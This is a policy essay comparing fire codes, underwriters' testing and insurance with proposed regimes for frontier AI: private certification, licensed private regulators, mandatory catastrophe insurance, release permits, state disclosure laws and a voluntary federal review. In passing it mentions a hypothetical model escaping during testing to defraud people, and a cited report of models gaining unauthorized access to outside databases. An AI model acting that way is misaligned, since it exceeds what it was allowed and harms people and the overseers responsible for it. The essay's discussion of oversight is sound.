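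A label has no legal force until a code requires listed equipment, and insurers also helped write the codes. After the San Francisco earthquake of 1906, UL helped the National Board of Fire Underwriters develop building codes, according to *Underwriters Laboratories Inc*.

Boiler insurers started about thirty years before UL and did their own inspections. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi and killed more than a thousand people. The following year, businessmen in Connecticut founded the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company, which inspected the boilers it insured. Sending an inspector who found a cracked plate in time cost the company much less than paying the claim for an explosion. A boiler insurer can also get access more easily than a fire inspector, because the owner agrees to inspections when buying the policy, while a fire inspector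 needs a warrant if the occupier refuses entry.

### Three plans for AI

Three proposals adapt parts of this arrangement. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would offer developers protection from some lawsuits if they volunteer for private certification. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) would require developers to buy regulation from a licensed private company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) would require them to buy insurance against catastrophes.

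| | Ball | Hadfield and Clark | Trout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets the goal | Private bodies write the safety standards | The government sets the outcome that private regulators must achieve | The government names the catastrophes that the policy must cover |
| Who tests | The private body, which audits each developer once a year | The private regulator | The insurer, which can make tests a condition of cover |
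| Who pays | Ball sets no fee but expects the bodies to compete on cost, which suggests that developers pay | The developer, under a contract with the regulator | The developer, through premiums |
| What happens if the tester is lax | A government commission revokes its licence, and every developer it certified loses protection | The government suspends, restricts or revokes its licence | The insurer pays the claims |

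Under Ball's plan, a certified developer could not be sued for harm that other people do with its models. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose owners do not have to compensate victims of fraud committed by phone. The protection would not cover reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent developers. A developer would also remain liable for its own use of a model, for example if the model escaped during a test and defrauded people. Developers could decline certification and stay under ordinary law.

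The protection covers misuse by customers, which includes much of what supporters of a permit fear, such as someone using a model to make a pathogen. Ball would accept a narrower version that no longer applied once the damage passed a set level, such as $500 million.

Ball also addresses the risk that developers will shop around for the most lenient certifier. Suppose companies A and B both use a lax one, and B's model causes a disaster. The commission revokes the certifier's licence, so A loses its protection too. A therefore has a reason to choose a stricter certifier. But the penalty is so heavy that the commission might hesitate to use it. If one body certified three of the five leading developers, revoking its licence would expose all three to lawsuits, even if only one had caused an accident.

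Hadfield and Clark start from a different worry. They think governments are too slow to turn public goals into technical rules for AI, but they don't want companies to choose the goals. (Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would have to buy these services.) Their example is the risk that a model helps somebody make a biological weapon:

1. The government announces a date by which every frontier developer must have a contract with a licensed testing company.
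2. An expert group sets a general test for the licence. A company's methods must justify "high confidence" that state-of-the-art attacks cannot get dangerous biological help out of a model.
3. Testing companies apply, and the group judges their methods.
4. Developers choose among the licensed companies and pay them.
5. The group keeps checking the results, and adds more specific requirements or measurements to the general test as it learns.

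The private regulators would compete on price and efficiency, while their licences would set the quality they had to meet. Hadfield and Clark argue that a government could find it easier to watch five or ten regulators than a thousand AI companies. That argument works for AI in hiring or banking, but Khan counts only about five frontier developers, so the government would have as many regulators to watch as developers. Hadfield and Clark also warn that two or three developers could not support a competitive market of regulators.

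Competition between private rule-makers can also leave an industry with too many competing standards. According to a history published by PASS, more than five national standards for electrical safety were in use by the end of the nineteenth century, which dismayed both manufacturers and insurers.

Trout's plan depends on an insurer's wish to avoid paying claims. Insurance can make people careless because somebody else will pay for their accidents, which economists call moral hazard. Trout concludes that an insurer's inspections and conditions are most likely to outweigh this carelessness when accidents are rare, severe and harmful to outsiders. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, gives the example of a homeowner who makes a house fire-resistant, which also protects the neighbours, but gets nothing for protecting them. An insurer that covers the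 whole street gains from every fire that doesn't spread, so it has more reason to pay for prevention. Similarly, a single insurer for all the frontier developers would benefit from safety research that no developer wants to fund for its rivals.

If many companies had to carry about $100 million of insurance each and exclusions were allowed, Trout expects that insurers would exclude catastrophes and the largest developers would insure themselves through subsidiaries. Trout would instead require a few frontier developers to carry at least $2 billion of cover for named catastrophes, from an insurer they do not own outright.

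Ordinary insurers would probably refuse to sell that much. Trout's conversations with them suggest that they might cover a few hundred million dollars for a yearly premium of 6 to 10 percent, so $300 million of cover would cost $18 million to $30 million a year. Trout expects the market to fail much above $500 million. The developers would then have to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers, or the government could make insurers share the risk in a joint pool.

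The American nuclear industry has both. American Nuclear Insurers, the joint pool, employs nuclear engineers to inspect power plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what they find. It is the closest modern counterpart to the Hartford boiler company. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance but did not fund this research.

Ball's plan conflicts with Trout's. If nobody can sue a developer for its customers' misuse, the developer has no reason to insure against such lawsuits, and no insurer has a reason to inspect for that risk. Trout wants liability to be stricter and clearer, so that insurers can't save money by hiring better lawyers instead of preventing harm.

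### Testers paid by the companies they test

A tester that relies on developers for its income has a reason to please them. Hadfield and Clark warn of two past failures. Credit rating agencies misjudged investments before the 2008 financial crisis, when they had no formal government oversight and were legally protected from liability for their errors. The Federal Aviation Administration relied heavily on Boeing to certify its own aircraft, and the agency's oversight was badly underfunded before two 737 MAX airliners crashed. Hadfield and Clark conclude that private regulation works only if the government pays for serious supervision and is willing to take licences away. They also expect rival testers to report each other's cheating.

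AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* doubts that this would be enough. A public body that checks the testers' work would need deep technical expertise and the independence to resist powerful companies. If the government could build such a body, it would have much less reason to outsource the testing. This objection is strong for frontier models but slightly overstated, because rechecking a sample of a tester's work takes fewer people than doing all of it, even if they need the same skills.

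The article also argues that UL is a poor precedent for testers with no money at stake. Fire insurers backed UL, and a lenient test could cost them money. Neither Ball's certifiers nor Hadfield and Clark's regulators would pay for a disaster they failed to prevent. They could lose their licences, but only if somebody discovered the failure and acted on it. The registered evaluators in Anthropic's draft bill may not have to pay either.

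Insurance answers this objection better than licensing does, but a mutual insurer would still belong to the developers it inspects. Trout replies that no single developer would control its board, and that each would put pressure on the others because they would share the losses. That seems plausible if one member is careless, but it is less reassuring if all the developers want to move fast at the same time.

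### The disappointing precedent of cyber insurance

The United States has tried relying on insurers to make computers safer. In October 2012, the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss expanding the market for cyber insurance, which covers losses from hacking and data breaches. Officials hoped that insurers would learn which protections worked and reward customers for using them, much as a fire insurer rewards a building owner for installing sprinklers. The market grew, but *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) argues that it did little to improve security.

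One reason is that insurers relied mainly on questionnaires. A company could truthfully say it used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, even if some old accounts didn't have it. Since insurers couldn't easily tell good security from bad, most of them set prices by a company's revenue and industry, so two hospitals with the same revenue might pay the same premium even if one had much better protection. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to do the same, because a model is even harder to assess than an office network. A developer that spent millions on safety tests would then get no discount.

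Insurers also prefer losses that don't all happen at once. A fire seldom burns down buildings in two cities, but a flaw in Windows can hit customers everywhere on the same day. Cyber insurers responded to this risk by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding some of the worst events. AI insurers could face the same problem, because many companies build their products on the same few models.

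Trout replies that cyber insurers have done better than this suggests. In 2017 the *WannaCry* and *NotPetya* attacks caused about $3 billion in insured losses, yet American cyber insurers lost only 32.4 percent of their premiums that year. Claims jumped in 2020 and 2021. Trout attributes this to the pandemic, while Schwarcz and Wolff attribute it to a surge in ransomware that insurers failed to predict. Some insurers now scan their customers' systems continuously. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits insurers' nervousness with making multi-factor authentication standard.

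The 2017 figures show that insurers charged enough to cover their losses, but not that they made anyone safer. An insurer can profit from careless customers by charging them enough. Trout concedes that profitable premiums are weak evidence that insurers can price one company's risk accurately, but argues that even crude premiums would help, because they would rise as a developer deployed its models more widely and might slow a race to release. Schwarcz and Wolff would rather have the government require tests, audits and reports of harm now. They note that Congress didn't require critical infrastructure companies to report cyber incidents until 2022, a decade after the Homeland Security meeting.

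### Half a million fires a year

Fire insurers had many fires to learn from. By 1916 the United States was having about 1,500 fires a day, with daily losses of about $600,000, or an average of $400 a fire. An insurer with thousands of policies could see in its own accounts how losses on brick houses differed from losses on wooden ones.

AI insurers have no comparable data. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that the available data comes from voluntary public reports, which probably cover a small and unrepresentative share of incidents because companies have good reason to hide their failures. Better reporting would help insurers assess common failures such as false answers and leaked data. It would help less with an engineered pandemic or a model that escapes its developer's control, because insurers can't wait for enough of those events to calculate an average loss.

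Trout thinks insurers can manage without a long record if they know which danger they are pricing. In the 1970s, nuclear insurers estimated one serious incident for every 400 years of operating a reactor, while a government report estimated one for every 20,000. For a fleet of 100 reactors, those rates mean an incident every four years or every 200 years. The insurers turned out to be roughly right. Insurers have done much worse with dangers they hadn't considered. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 cost them $32.5 billion, many stopped covering terrorism or sharply limited their cover.

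The nuclear example shows that good estimates are possible with little data, but a reactor changes far less over its lifetime than AI models do from one year to the next. Trout's best reply is that testers can attack a live AI model cheaply and repeatedly, which nobody can do to a nuclear plant. UL did the same when it burned materials in a furnace to learn what a real fire would do to them. If laboratory tests resemble the real danger closely enough, they can make up for missing loss records.

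### When the damage is larger than the policy

Insurance could help when a developer is too small to pay for the harm it causes. Trout estimates that a company can buy at most about $20 billion of ordinary property and liability cover. Using 2025 financial figures, Trout concludes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could survive a bill of that size and that smaller developers would probably go bankrupt, but is unsure about OpenAI. Compulsory insurance would let a small developer's victims collect from an insurer, and would charge the developer for the risk in advance.

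Insurance can cover only a small part of the damage from the largest disasters. A $20 billion policy would cover 1 percent of the damage from a $2 trillion catastrophe, and the $2 billion policy that Trout proposes as a minimum would cover 0.1 percent. All American property and casualty insurers together have only about $1.1 trillion in spare capital. The limit also gives the insurer less reason to care how far the damage exceeds $2 billion, because it pays the same amount beyond that point.

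Trout expects this to matter little, since a very large disaster and an enormous one probably call for much the same precautions. That is a reasonable guess for a stolen model or a cyberattack. In the worst cases, the payout would hardly help, so the argument for insurance rests on the inspections it would pay for.

### What insurers are selling

AIUC launched publicly in July 2025, offering audits, liability cover and a safety standard called AIUC-1, and its founders cited UL and car crash tests as their models (Fortune, 2025). In February 2026 it issued a policy to ElevenLabs, which makes AI voice software. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) describes cover for leaked data and for financial losses caused by an AI agent's false statements. AIUC-1, the standard behind the policy, has 50 requirements. Other start-ups in the market include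 Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch, and a few insurers had already been selling narrow guarantees of an AI system's performance for years.

Sharkey and Abraham, in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, expect AI insurance to grow as cyber insurance did, from small beginnings to a $16.5 billion business in the United States. They note that older policies already cover some AI accidents without mentioning AI. By contrast, Shostack + Friends' *AI Insurance Won't Save You* predicts that no customer will ever receive a payout.

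For now, however, many established insurers are adding AI exclusions to their policies. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance industry research group, which found that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability and struggles with five more. The worst problem is that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist.

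The insurance that would matter most for frontier models is the hardest to buy. In January 2026 Trout wrote that OpenAI and Anthropic could not get enough insurance even for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they already faced, which concerned harms far smaller than the catastrophes experts fear. Existing policies almost certainly exclude warlike acts, radiological harm and critical infrastructure failure. According to CSIS, cyber insurance took about twenty years to mature. At that pace, an AI insurance market that began in 2025 would mature around 2045.

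## The case against a release permit

People who doubt that insurers will police AI can still oppose a release permit. Opponents disagree about why, and a permit could overcome one of their objections but not another. Some think officials couldn't do the inspections, because nobody can yet define or measure what they would be approving. Others think officials would be inspecting the wrong thing, or that the permit's burdens would outweigh its benefits.

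### Why drug approval is a poor fit

People who propose licensing AI think less often of a fire department than of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new medicine may go on sale in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) asked in *An FDA for AI?* whether the FDA's method would suit frontier models. Under this method, which they call approval regulation, the regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may go ahead. The testing and the approval decision support each other. A company tests more because the regulator sets a higher bar than the company would set for itself. A drug company also has reason to behave well, because it earns most from its newest drugs and the same office will judge its next one.

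A release permit would combine testing with a veto, as drug approval does. Carpenter and Ezell think frontier AI lacks several things that make this combination work for drugs.

Patients take the same molecule that the drug company tested and the regulator approved, but customers can train an AI model further on their own data or connect it to other software. Either change can make the model more dangerous, so a regulator would have to decide how much change makes a new model. Evidence about models is also harder to pool. A rare side effect can show up when thousands of patients take the same drug, but an accident with one altered model may reveal little about the risks of another. And a drug that fails its trials goes unused, while a thief could copy and use a model that its developer never released. That risk pushes the regulator towards the much bigger job of licensing training or data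 centres as well.

Drug regulators also know whom they are regulating, and drug companies have departments for dealing with regulators. The leading AI developers are well known too, but cheaper training methods could bring in smaller developers without the staff for extensive reporting. The business that deploys a model is often not the one that trained it. It may set its own safeguards but lack the information needed to test them.

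Measuring the danger is harder still. Drug trials look for familiar harms, such as liver damage, in enough patients to estimate how often they occur. With AI, regulators may be able to list the possible disasters but not estimate the probability of any of them, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. They may not even be able to complete the list, because testers who attack a model mostly look for failures they have already imagined. Financial regulators ran stress tests before the 2008 crisis, but didn't test for a severe enough fall in house prices.

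Someone also has to check that the tests took place. Hospitals, funding agencies and outside statisticians see parts of a drug trial, while a developer can test a model entirely in private. Even the FDA has trouble getting studies done once a drug is on sale. By 2013, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do follow-up studies of drugs it approved in 2008. Bank supervision is more thorough, but it takes a large staff. American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022.

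A release permit would also be harder to enforce for AI models than for drugs. An unapproved drug is difficult to sell on a large scale, partly because health insurers won't pay for it, but a developer might train a model without reporting it or move to a country with weaker rules. However, large training runs use so much computing power that data centre owners could probably detect them, at least while training remains expensive.

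Carpenter and Ezell consider enforcement and the lack of established indicators of catastrophic risk the most serious of these obstacles, but they don't conclude that a permit is impossible. A federal law of 1906 let officials inspect drugs and remove them from the market, but didn't let them block most drugs before sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and from 1962 manufacturers had to prove that their drugs worked. Regulators learned from their own experience and from advances in statistics and pharmacology. Officials could likewise learn what to test AI for by starting with lighter rules, such as registration and incident reports. Countries also wouldn't necessarily compete to have the weakest rules. Europe long had looser drug approval than the United States, but later moved towards the American standard.

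The drawback is that this took 56 years. Carpenter and Ezell concede that the most catastrophic risks may call for strict rules from the start, because a country may not recover from the event it would otherwise have learned from. Permit advocates make nearly the same argument. Some of the mismatches also matter less than they did in 2024. Khan counts about five frontier labs, so officials could easily find the applicants. The problem of measurement remains, and it is the best reason to think that even a carefully granted permit could mean little.

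### Regulating the company instead of the model

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, would let the government supervise frontier AI but would change what it supervises. The law would cover large developers, whatever models they happened to be making. Their sample text covers anyone who spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced, general-purpose AI. (This is the same Ball who proposed private certification.)

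The main objection is to choosing which models to regulate by how much computation went into training them. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in September 2024, used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. That same month OpenAI released o1, a model that gives better answers when it spends longer working on a question. A smaller version, o1-mini, could beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding but would almost certainly have fallen outside the bill.

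The computation is also hard to count. A legislature could decide whether repeated work counts twice when a training run fails halfway and the developer restarts it from a saved copy, and whether the total includes the computation used to produce artificial training data. But those rules would go out of date quickly, and developers could arrange their training to stay just under the threshold.

Even a perfect threshold would miss some dangers. A spy might steal a secret training method, or a hostile employee might sabotage the systems that monitor a model. Two models may also be more dangerous together than apart. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a highly capable autonomous model without secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. An inspector who examined either one alone might find little to worry about.

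One argument against a release permit is that AI developers are more like banks than drug makers. A bank's products can become risky overnight because of a failure elsewhere in the business, whereas a pill that has left the factory seldom becomes more dangerous because of what the manufacturer does next. So a covered developer might report regularly on new abilities and dangerous tendencies in any of its models, and again whenever it made a decision likely to add substantial risk. That way, nobody would have to settle whether an altered model was legally a new one.

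A developer could try to stay below the spending threshold by splitting its spending among several companies. Banking and labour law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and the split would be easy to spot among so few developers. Small developers are a worse problem. If a company spending well below the threshold can build a model that helps someone make a biological weapon, this system will miss it. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit they have no very good answer.

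Their argument counts against approving models one at a time, but not against licensing as such. They leave open how strict the supervision should be, and the options they consider go as far as the regime for nuclear power plants, which includes operating licences and continuous inspection. ARI has already moved toward their approach, with examiners who stay at the company and a threshold that includes the company's spending. A fire permit is also closer to their scheme than drug approval is, because it covers a particular owner running a particular operation at a particular place.

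In the longer term, ARI plans to replace the computation threshold with one based on what models can do. That would give a developer a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring it under regulation. Government testers would help with developers that the law already covers, but not with one that is trying to stay outside it.

### Making AI safer where people use it

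Narayanan and Kapoor, two computer scientists, think trying to control who gets powerful AI is a mistake. Their *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, compares AI to earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity, which took decades to change the economy. They expect people to remain in control of AI. They call catastrophic loss of control a speculative risk, meaning one that may turn out to be zero, and worry more about deliberate misuse.

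"AI as Normal Technology" uses "nonproliferation" for policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, including licences to build or distribute it. Its objections are mostly practical. The knowledge needed to build capable models is already widespread, and criminals can ignore licensing rules. As training gets cheaper, officials would need increasingly intrusive powers to enforce those rules. If only a few approved models remained, a flaw in one could expose everybody who relied on it, much as computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A society that had relied on restricting access to models would also be badly prepared when one leaked.

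Narayanan and Kapoor would put the effort into resilience, the ability to withstand harm and recover from it. For biological weapons, that means screening orders for synthetic biology materials and tracking dangerous supplies. For hacking, it means rewarding people who report software flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their own systems. Tools that automatically find software flaws have outperformed unaided humans for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders made good use of these tools, partly because they had better access to their own systems than attackers did.

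Under the test in their later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a restriction needs more justification if it acts on a harm that hasn't happened yet, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. A release permit passed by Congress would meet the first two conditions but not the third. Kapoor and Narayanan treat voluntary testing before release as a mild measure and think it could give defenders more time to prepare.

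Fire codes give opponents of a release permit some support. A fire code mostly regulates garages that store petrol, and leaves refineries free to sell it. But under Seattle's draft rules, a new explosive needs federal approval first. Much of the disagreement about release permits is about whether a frontier model is more like petrol or a new explosive.

Events since April 2025 have made the confident version of the petrol view harder to hold. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, notes that AI models have exploited previously unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorization. None of this was a catastrophe. But Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that an AI system would have to prove itself in less important work before anyone gave it power over important decisions. That requirement protects people less if a model can gain access that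 nobody gave it.

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Helen Toner also doubts nonproliferation but thinks its opponents stop too early, because a policy can be draconian and unworkable while the danger it was meant to address remains. She proposes using "adaptation buffers" to build defences before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. A task that needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip within a couple of years. Kapoor and Narayanan describe a shorter gap, of a few months at most, between the best models and those that the public can use. A permit could extend that gap slightly and would warn officials about what was coming, but it would be worth much less if nobody used the time to fix the hospitals' computers.

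### Fire safety came in layers

Jason Crawford draws a similar lesson from fire in The Roots of Progress' *No silver bullet*. Large parts of cities used to burn down regularly, as in London in 1666, Chicago in 1871 and Tokyo in 1923, and no single invention ended this. Steam pumps threw more water than hand pumps, but they needed hydrants, and hydrants needed a water system that could supply a sudden surge. Telegraphs and telephones helped firefighters arrive sooner, and automatic sprinklers began to put out fires before anyone arrived.

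Electric light replaced candles and gas lamps, though shoddy wiring was itself a fire hazard until testing improved. Builders also switched from wood to brick, stone and concrete. Crawford thinks this was a sturdier protection than trying to stop every spark, because it removed the fuel. By the same reasoning, securing laboratories and computer networks so that a dangerous model can do less harm would protect better than a permit meant to stop its release.

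This argument counts against relying on a permit, but only weakly against having one. Crawford's layers included building and safety codes, and he objects to people in AI safety who dismiss any measure that doesn't give complete protection. A permit that catches some dangerous models would be another layer.

Cities burned for centuries before all the layers were in place, and it took the Iroquois Theatre and Triangle Shirtwaist fires for people to learn about exits and locked doors. Crawford acknowledges the worry that some AI disasters could be too severe to learn from in this way. If so, slow improvement is a poor way to prevent those disasters, even if it is the right way to prevent most others.

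### Delay, incumbents and free speech

Even a competent permit office would delay releases. Industry representatives argued that the longer review first proposed for the 2026 executive order would slow product releases, according to EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity*. The delay would also reduce safety in one respect, since people would wait longer for models that can help them find and repair software flaws.

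A 30-day review would delay each model by up to a month, but the delays wouldn't accumulate. A developer that releases a model every four months could still do so, with each release shifted by 30 days. The delay would grow only if the testers fell behind, or if the developer needed customers' reactions to one version before it could build the next. Permit advocates propose deadlines for the reviews, which answer the objection fairly well as long as the office has enough staff to test properly in that time.

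Critics also suspect that safety rules protect the companies that are already ahead. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export Control the Future* criticizes AI policy for often blurring the line between national security and protecting incumbents. If compliance costs any developer $20 million a year, it takes 2 percent of a $1 billion budget but 20 percent of a $100 million one.

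Permit advocates reply that their spending thresholds exempt small developers. That protects most start-ups, but not one that grows large enough to challenge the leaders. Carpenter and Ezell suspect that approval regulation works best in an industry with a few large companies, because the regulator can keep track of them. If they are right, the concentration that critics fear would make the permit office's job easier, and the office would have little reason to resist it.

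The objection about free speech is more fundamental. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that the federal government once restricted exports of encryption software and criminally investigated a programmer for releasing some. Protesters wore T-shirts printed with encryption code. Court rulings and executive action rolled the restrictions back, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. In 1995, after the Oklahoma City bombing, the first draft of a Senate bill would have made it a crime to distribute bomb-making information on the internet. The version that passed covered only people who knowingly helped someone commit a crime.

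The First Amendment makes American courts especially wary of prior restraints, which are rules that require official permission before publication. A developer that wants to publish an open-weight model could argue that a release permit is a prior restraint. The government could answer that the model's parameters are part of a machine, and that it is regulating what the machine does. The Supreme Court's remark in *See v. City of Seattle* that it did not question licensing programmes is little help here, because the case was about searches.

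A concert hall's fire permit is not considered censorship, because the official checks the exits and not the music. But officials deciding on a release permit would sometimes have to judge what a model says, because one of the permit's main purposes would be to find out whether the model will tell someone how to make a pathogen. Permit advocates can reduce the risk of abuse with published criteria, short deadlines and an appeal to a court, but it is uncertain whether that would satisfy a judge. The government's case would probably be stronger against a company selling access to a model than against a researcher publishing one.

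Narayanan and Kapoor warn that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that some safety research requires. ARI would not license training, and university projects would fall far below its threshold, so most research could continue. But outsiders studying the inner workings of the largest models would still depend on developers or on open-weight releases.

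Narayanan and Kapoor also argue more broadly that a liberal state cannot legitimately restrict freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Taken strictly, this would rule out much ordinary safety law, since a fire code binds even a club owner who is sure the club won't burn. But fire officials can point to clubs that did burn, while supporters of a release permit have to rely much more on forecasts.

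### State laws that require disclosure

Several American states now regulate frontier developers without requiring a permit. California's law, Senate Bill 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It mainly requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures and to report incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns (Center Forward, 2026). It targets catastrophic risk, which means serious injury to more than 50 people or $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

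New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, and the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* notes that it also creates an oversight office. Illinois's law then added a requirement that an independent auditor check whether developers follow their own policies, as Fortune (2026) reported while the bill awaited the governor's signature. The GW Regulatory Studies Center thinks the states coordinated these laws, since they share definitions and core duties.

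The final laws are less strict than earlier proposals. According to CSIS, early versions of the New York bill and a July 2025 version of the California bill required outside evaluation, but both final laws leave it optional. None of the three laws has the shutdown requirement that made California's earlier bill so controversial.

Ziosi and colleagues defend California's approach as a way out of an "evidence dilemma". If lawmakers act too early, they may lock in bad rules, and if they wait, they may leave people exposed. So the state lets developers design their own precautions, requires them to disclose the evidence, and gives public bodies the means to check it. This resembles the gradual learning that Carpenter and Ezell recommend. But Ziosi and colleagues also say that California needs better ways to evaluate models, fuller reports of serious incidents, and a response to AI that might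 automate its own development.

These laws are like requiring a club to publish its fire plan. Illinois also has someone check that the club follows the plan, but a club with a poor plan could pass. Disclosure may embarrass a developer into improving a weak policy, and it lets officials and journalists compare the policy with later events. It doesn't give anybody the power to block a model's release over inadequate precautions.

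### A federal review that developers may decline

The federal government has chosen a voluntary review under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2 and the government printed on June 5. Accounts of the order's date differ because Trump nearly signed an earlier version. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by a lobbying firm, says he rejected that version hours before a signing planned for May 21. Pompilio's *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (2026) adds that on May 22 Politico published a leaked draft nearly identical to the final text.

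*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, describes a narrow review. The National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence, helps develop a classified test of how well models can carry out cyber operations. Its director then decides which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. The public may have to wait longer. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would apparently fall outside the scheme.

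The order creates no compulsory permit, but Congress still could create one. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) tells lawmakers that a voluntary review could leave gaps if major developers stay out, if the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the danger. These possible gaps are permit advocates' best reply to the view that the order is enough. CAISI, the government's testing office, has separate agreements to test models from five leading developers before release, according to CSIS, but these are voluntary too. The government has also been willing to use compulsion. Ten days after the order, it restricted access to two Anthropic models.

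Congress had begun to debate a bipartisan frontier AI law by mid-June, according to Goodwin's *Congress and State Lawmakers Are Racing to Keep Up With AI* (2026). The Congressional Research Service describes a discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026, that covers transparency and security testing.

### The unpublished rules

The order gave officials until August 1 to work out the details of the voluntary review. On August 3 a White House official confirmed that they had finished but gave no details, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). The White House would not disclose who had seen the document or when companies would start using it (Constantin, *The White House says its AI framework is done*, 2026). After an August 4 meeting with large technology companies, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost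 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported one of the framework's terms, an exemption for cheaper open models.

In September more than 25 organizations from the left and right, led by ARI and the Center for Democracy and Technology, asked the White House to publish the framework. They objected, as Stan (2026) explains in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, that the White House had previewed the rules to selected companies and generally left out smaller and open-source developers, so the largest labs could prepare while the others had to guess. The framework was still unpublished on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

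The argument that licensing favours incumbents is weaker here, because the voluntary scheme already seems to favour them by keeping its rules secret. Unlike Seattle's thresholds for a fire permit, which anyone can look up, the threshold for a covered model isn't public, though a small AI developer may ask the government whether its own model qualifies.

There are good reasons to keep some of the testing secret, since developers could train their models to do well on published questions and details of the hacking tests might help attackers. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outsider to catch mistakes, and that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner. As a compromise, it proposes that federally funded research centres with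 security clearance check the assessments and that a civilian standards agency publish the criteria for partners, while the test questions could stay classified.

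## Does fire inspection prevent fires?

Fire codes are a good model for AI only if fire inspection works, and the evidence that it does is thin. The best-known study, from the 1970s, compared nine cities, and there seems to be no large randomised trial that measured the effect of inspection on the number of fires. Records are better on what officials did, or failed to do, before particular deadly fires.

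### Nine cities in the 1970s

In 1977 and 1978 the NFPA and the Urban Institute, a research organisation, studied whether some ways of inspecting buildings led to fewer fires. The Portland City Auditor's *Commercial Building Fire Inspections* (2000) summarises their report, *Fire Code Inspections and Fire Prevention: What Methods Lead to Success?* Of the 11 American cities the researchers studied closely, three reported inspecting most properties twice a year and eight once a year. For each property that had a fire, the researchers counted the months since its last inspection and found that many cities inspected less often than they had reported.

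Among the nine cities whose true inspection frequency could be worked out, those that did not inspect most of their public buildings every year had a third to a half more fires than those that did. Their rate of fires causing at least $5,000 of damage was more than double that of the other cities.

The cities with annual inspections had 25 to 33 percent fewer fires than the other cities. Inspectors can't have prevented all of those fires by removing hazards, because the visible hazards an inspector is likely to remove caused only 4 to 8 percent of building fires. Carelessness and electrical or mechanical failure caused 40 to 60 percent. The researchers guessed that the rest of the difference came from persuasion, with owners taking more care because they saw an inspector every year.

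That may be right, but a city that inspects everything every year may also be richer or better run, or have newer buildings. Nine cities are too few to separate these explanations. The researchers also found lower fire rates where ordinary firefighters did much of the inspecting. But the cities that used only full-time inspectors were the same ones that failed to inspect most buildings annually, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. Firefighters who have walked through a building may also be better at putting out a fire there, which could help explain why the gap was wider for larger fires.

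People in the fire service still cite the study, sometimes too generously. Coffman, in *Code Enforcement*, a trade article, writes that places without code enforcement had more than twice the fire rate of places with it. All 11 cities in the close study reported regular inspections, so the comparison was between more inspection and less. (Coffman also gives a larger sample, of 17 cities and one county.)

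### Portland triples its inspections

Portland, Oregon, used the study to justify a much bigger inspection programme, which began in August 1998. Within two years, annual inspections rose from 6,477 to 21,015. Inspectors found more than 68,000 violations, and owners corrected more than 58,000 of them. Meanwhile, fires in commercial buildings rose by 5 percent.

The Portland City Auditor concluded that it was too early to tell whether the programme worked, but the auditor's figures allow a rough comparison because the programme left out houses for one or two families.

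| Fires in Portland | 1989–90 | 1997–98, before the programme | 1999–2000, estimated from seven months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial buildings, which inspectors visit | 412 | 276 | 289 |
| One- and two-family houses, which they do not | 653 | 443 | 489 |

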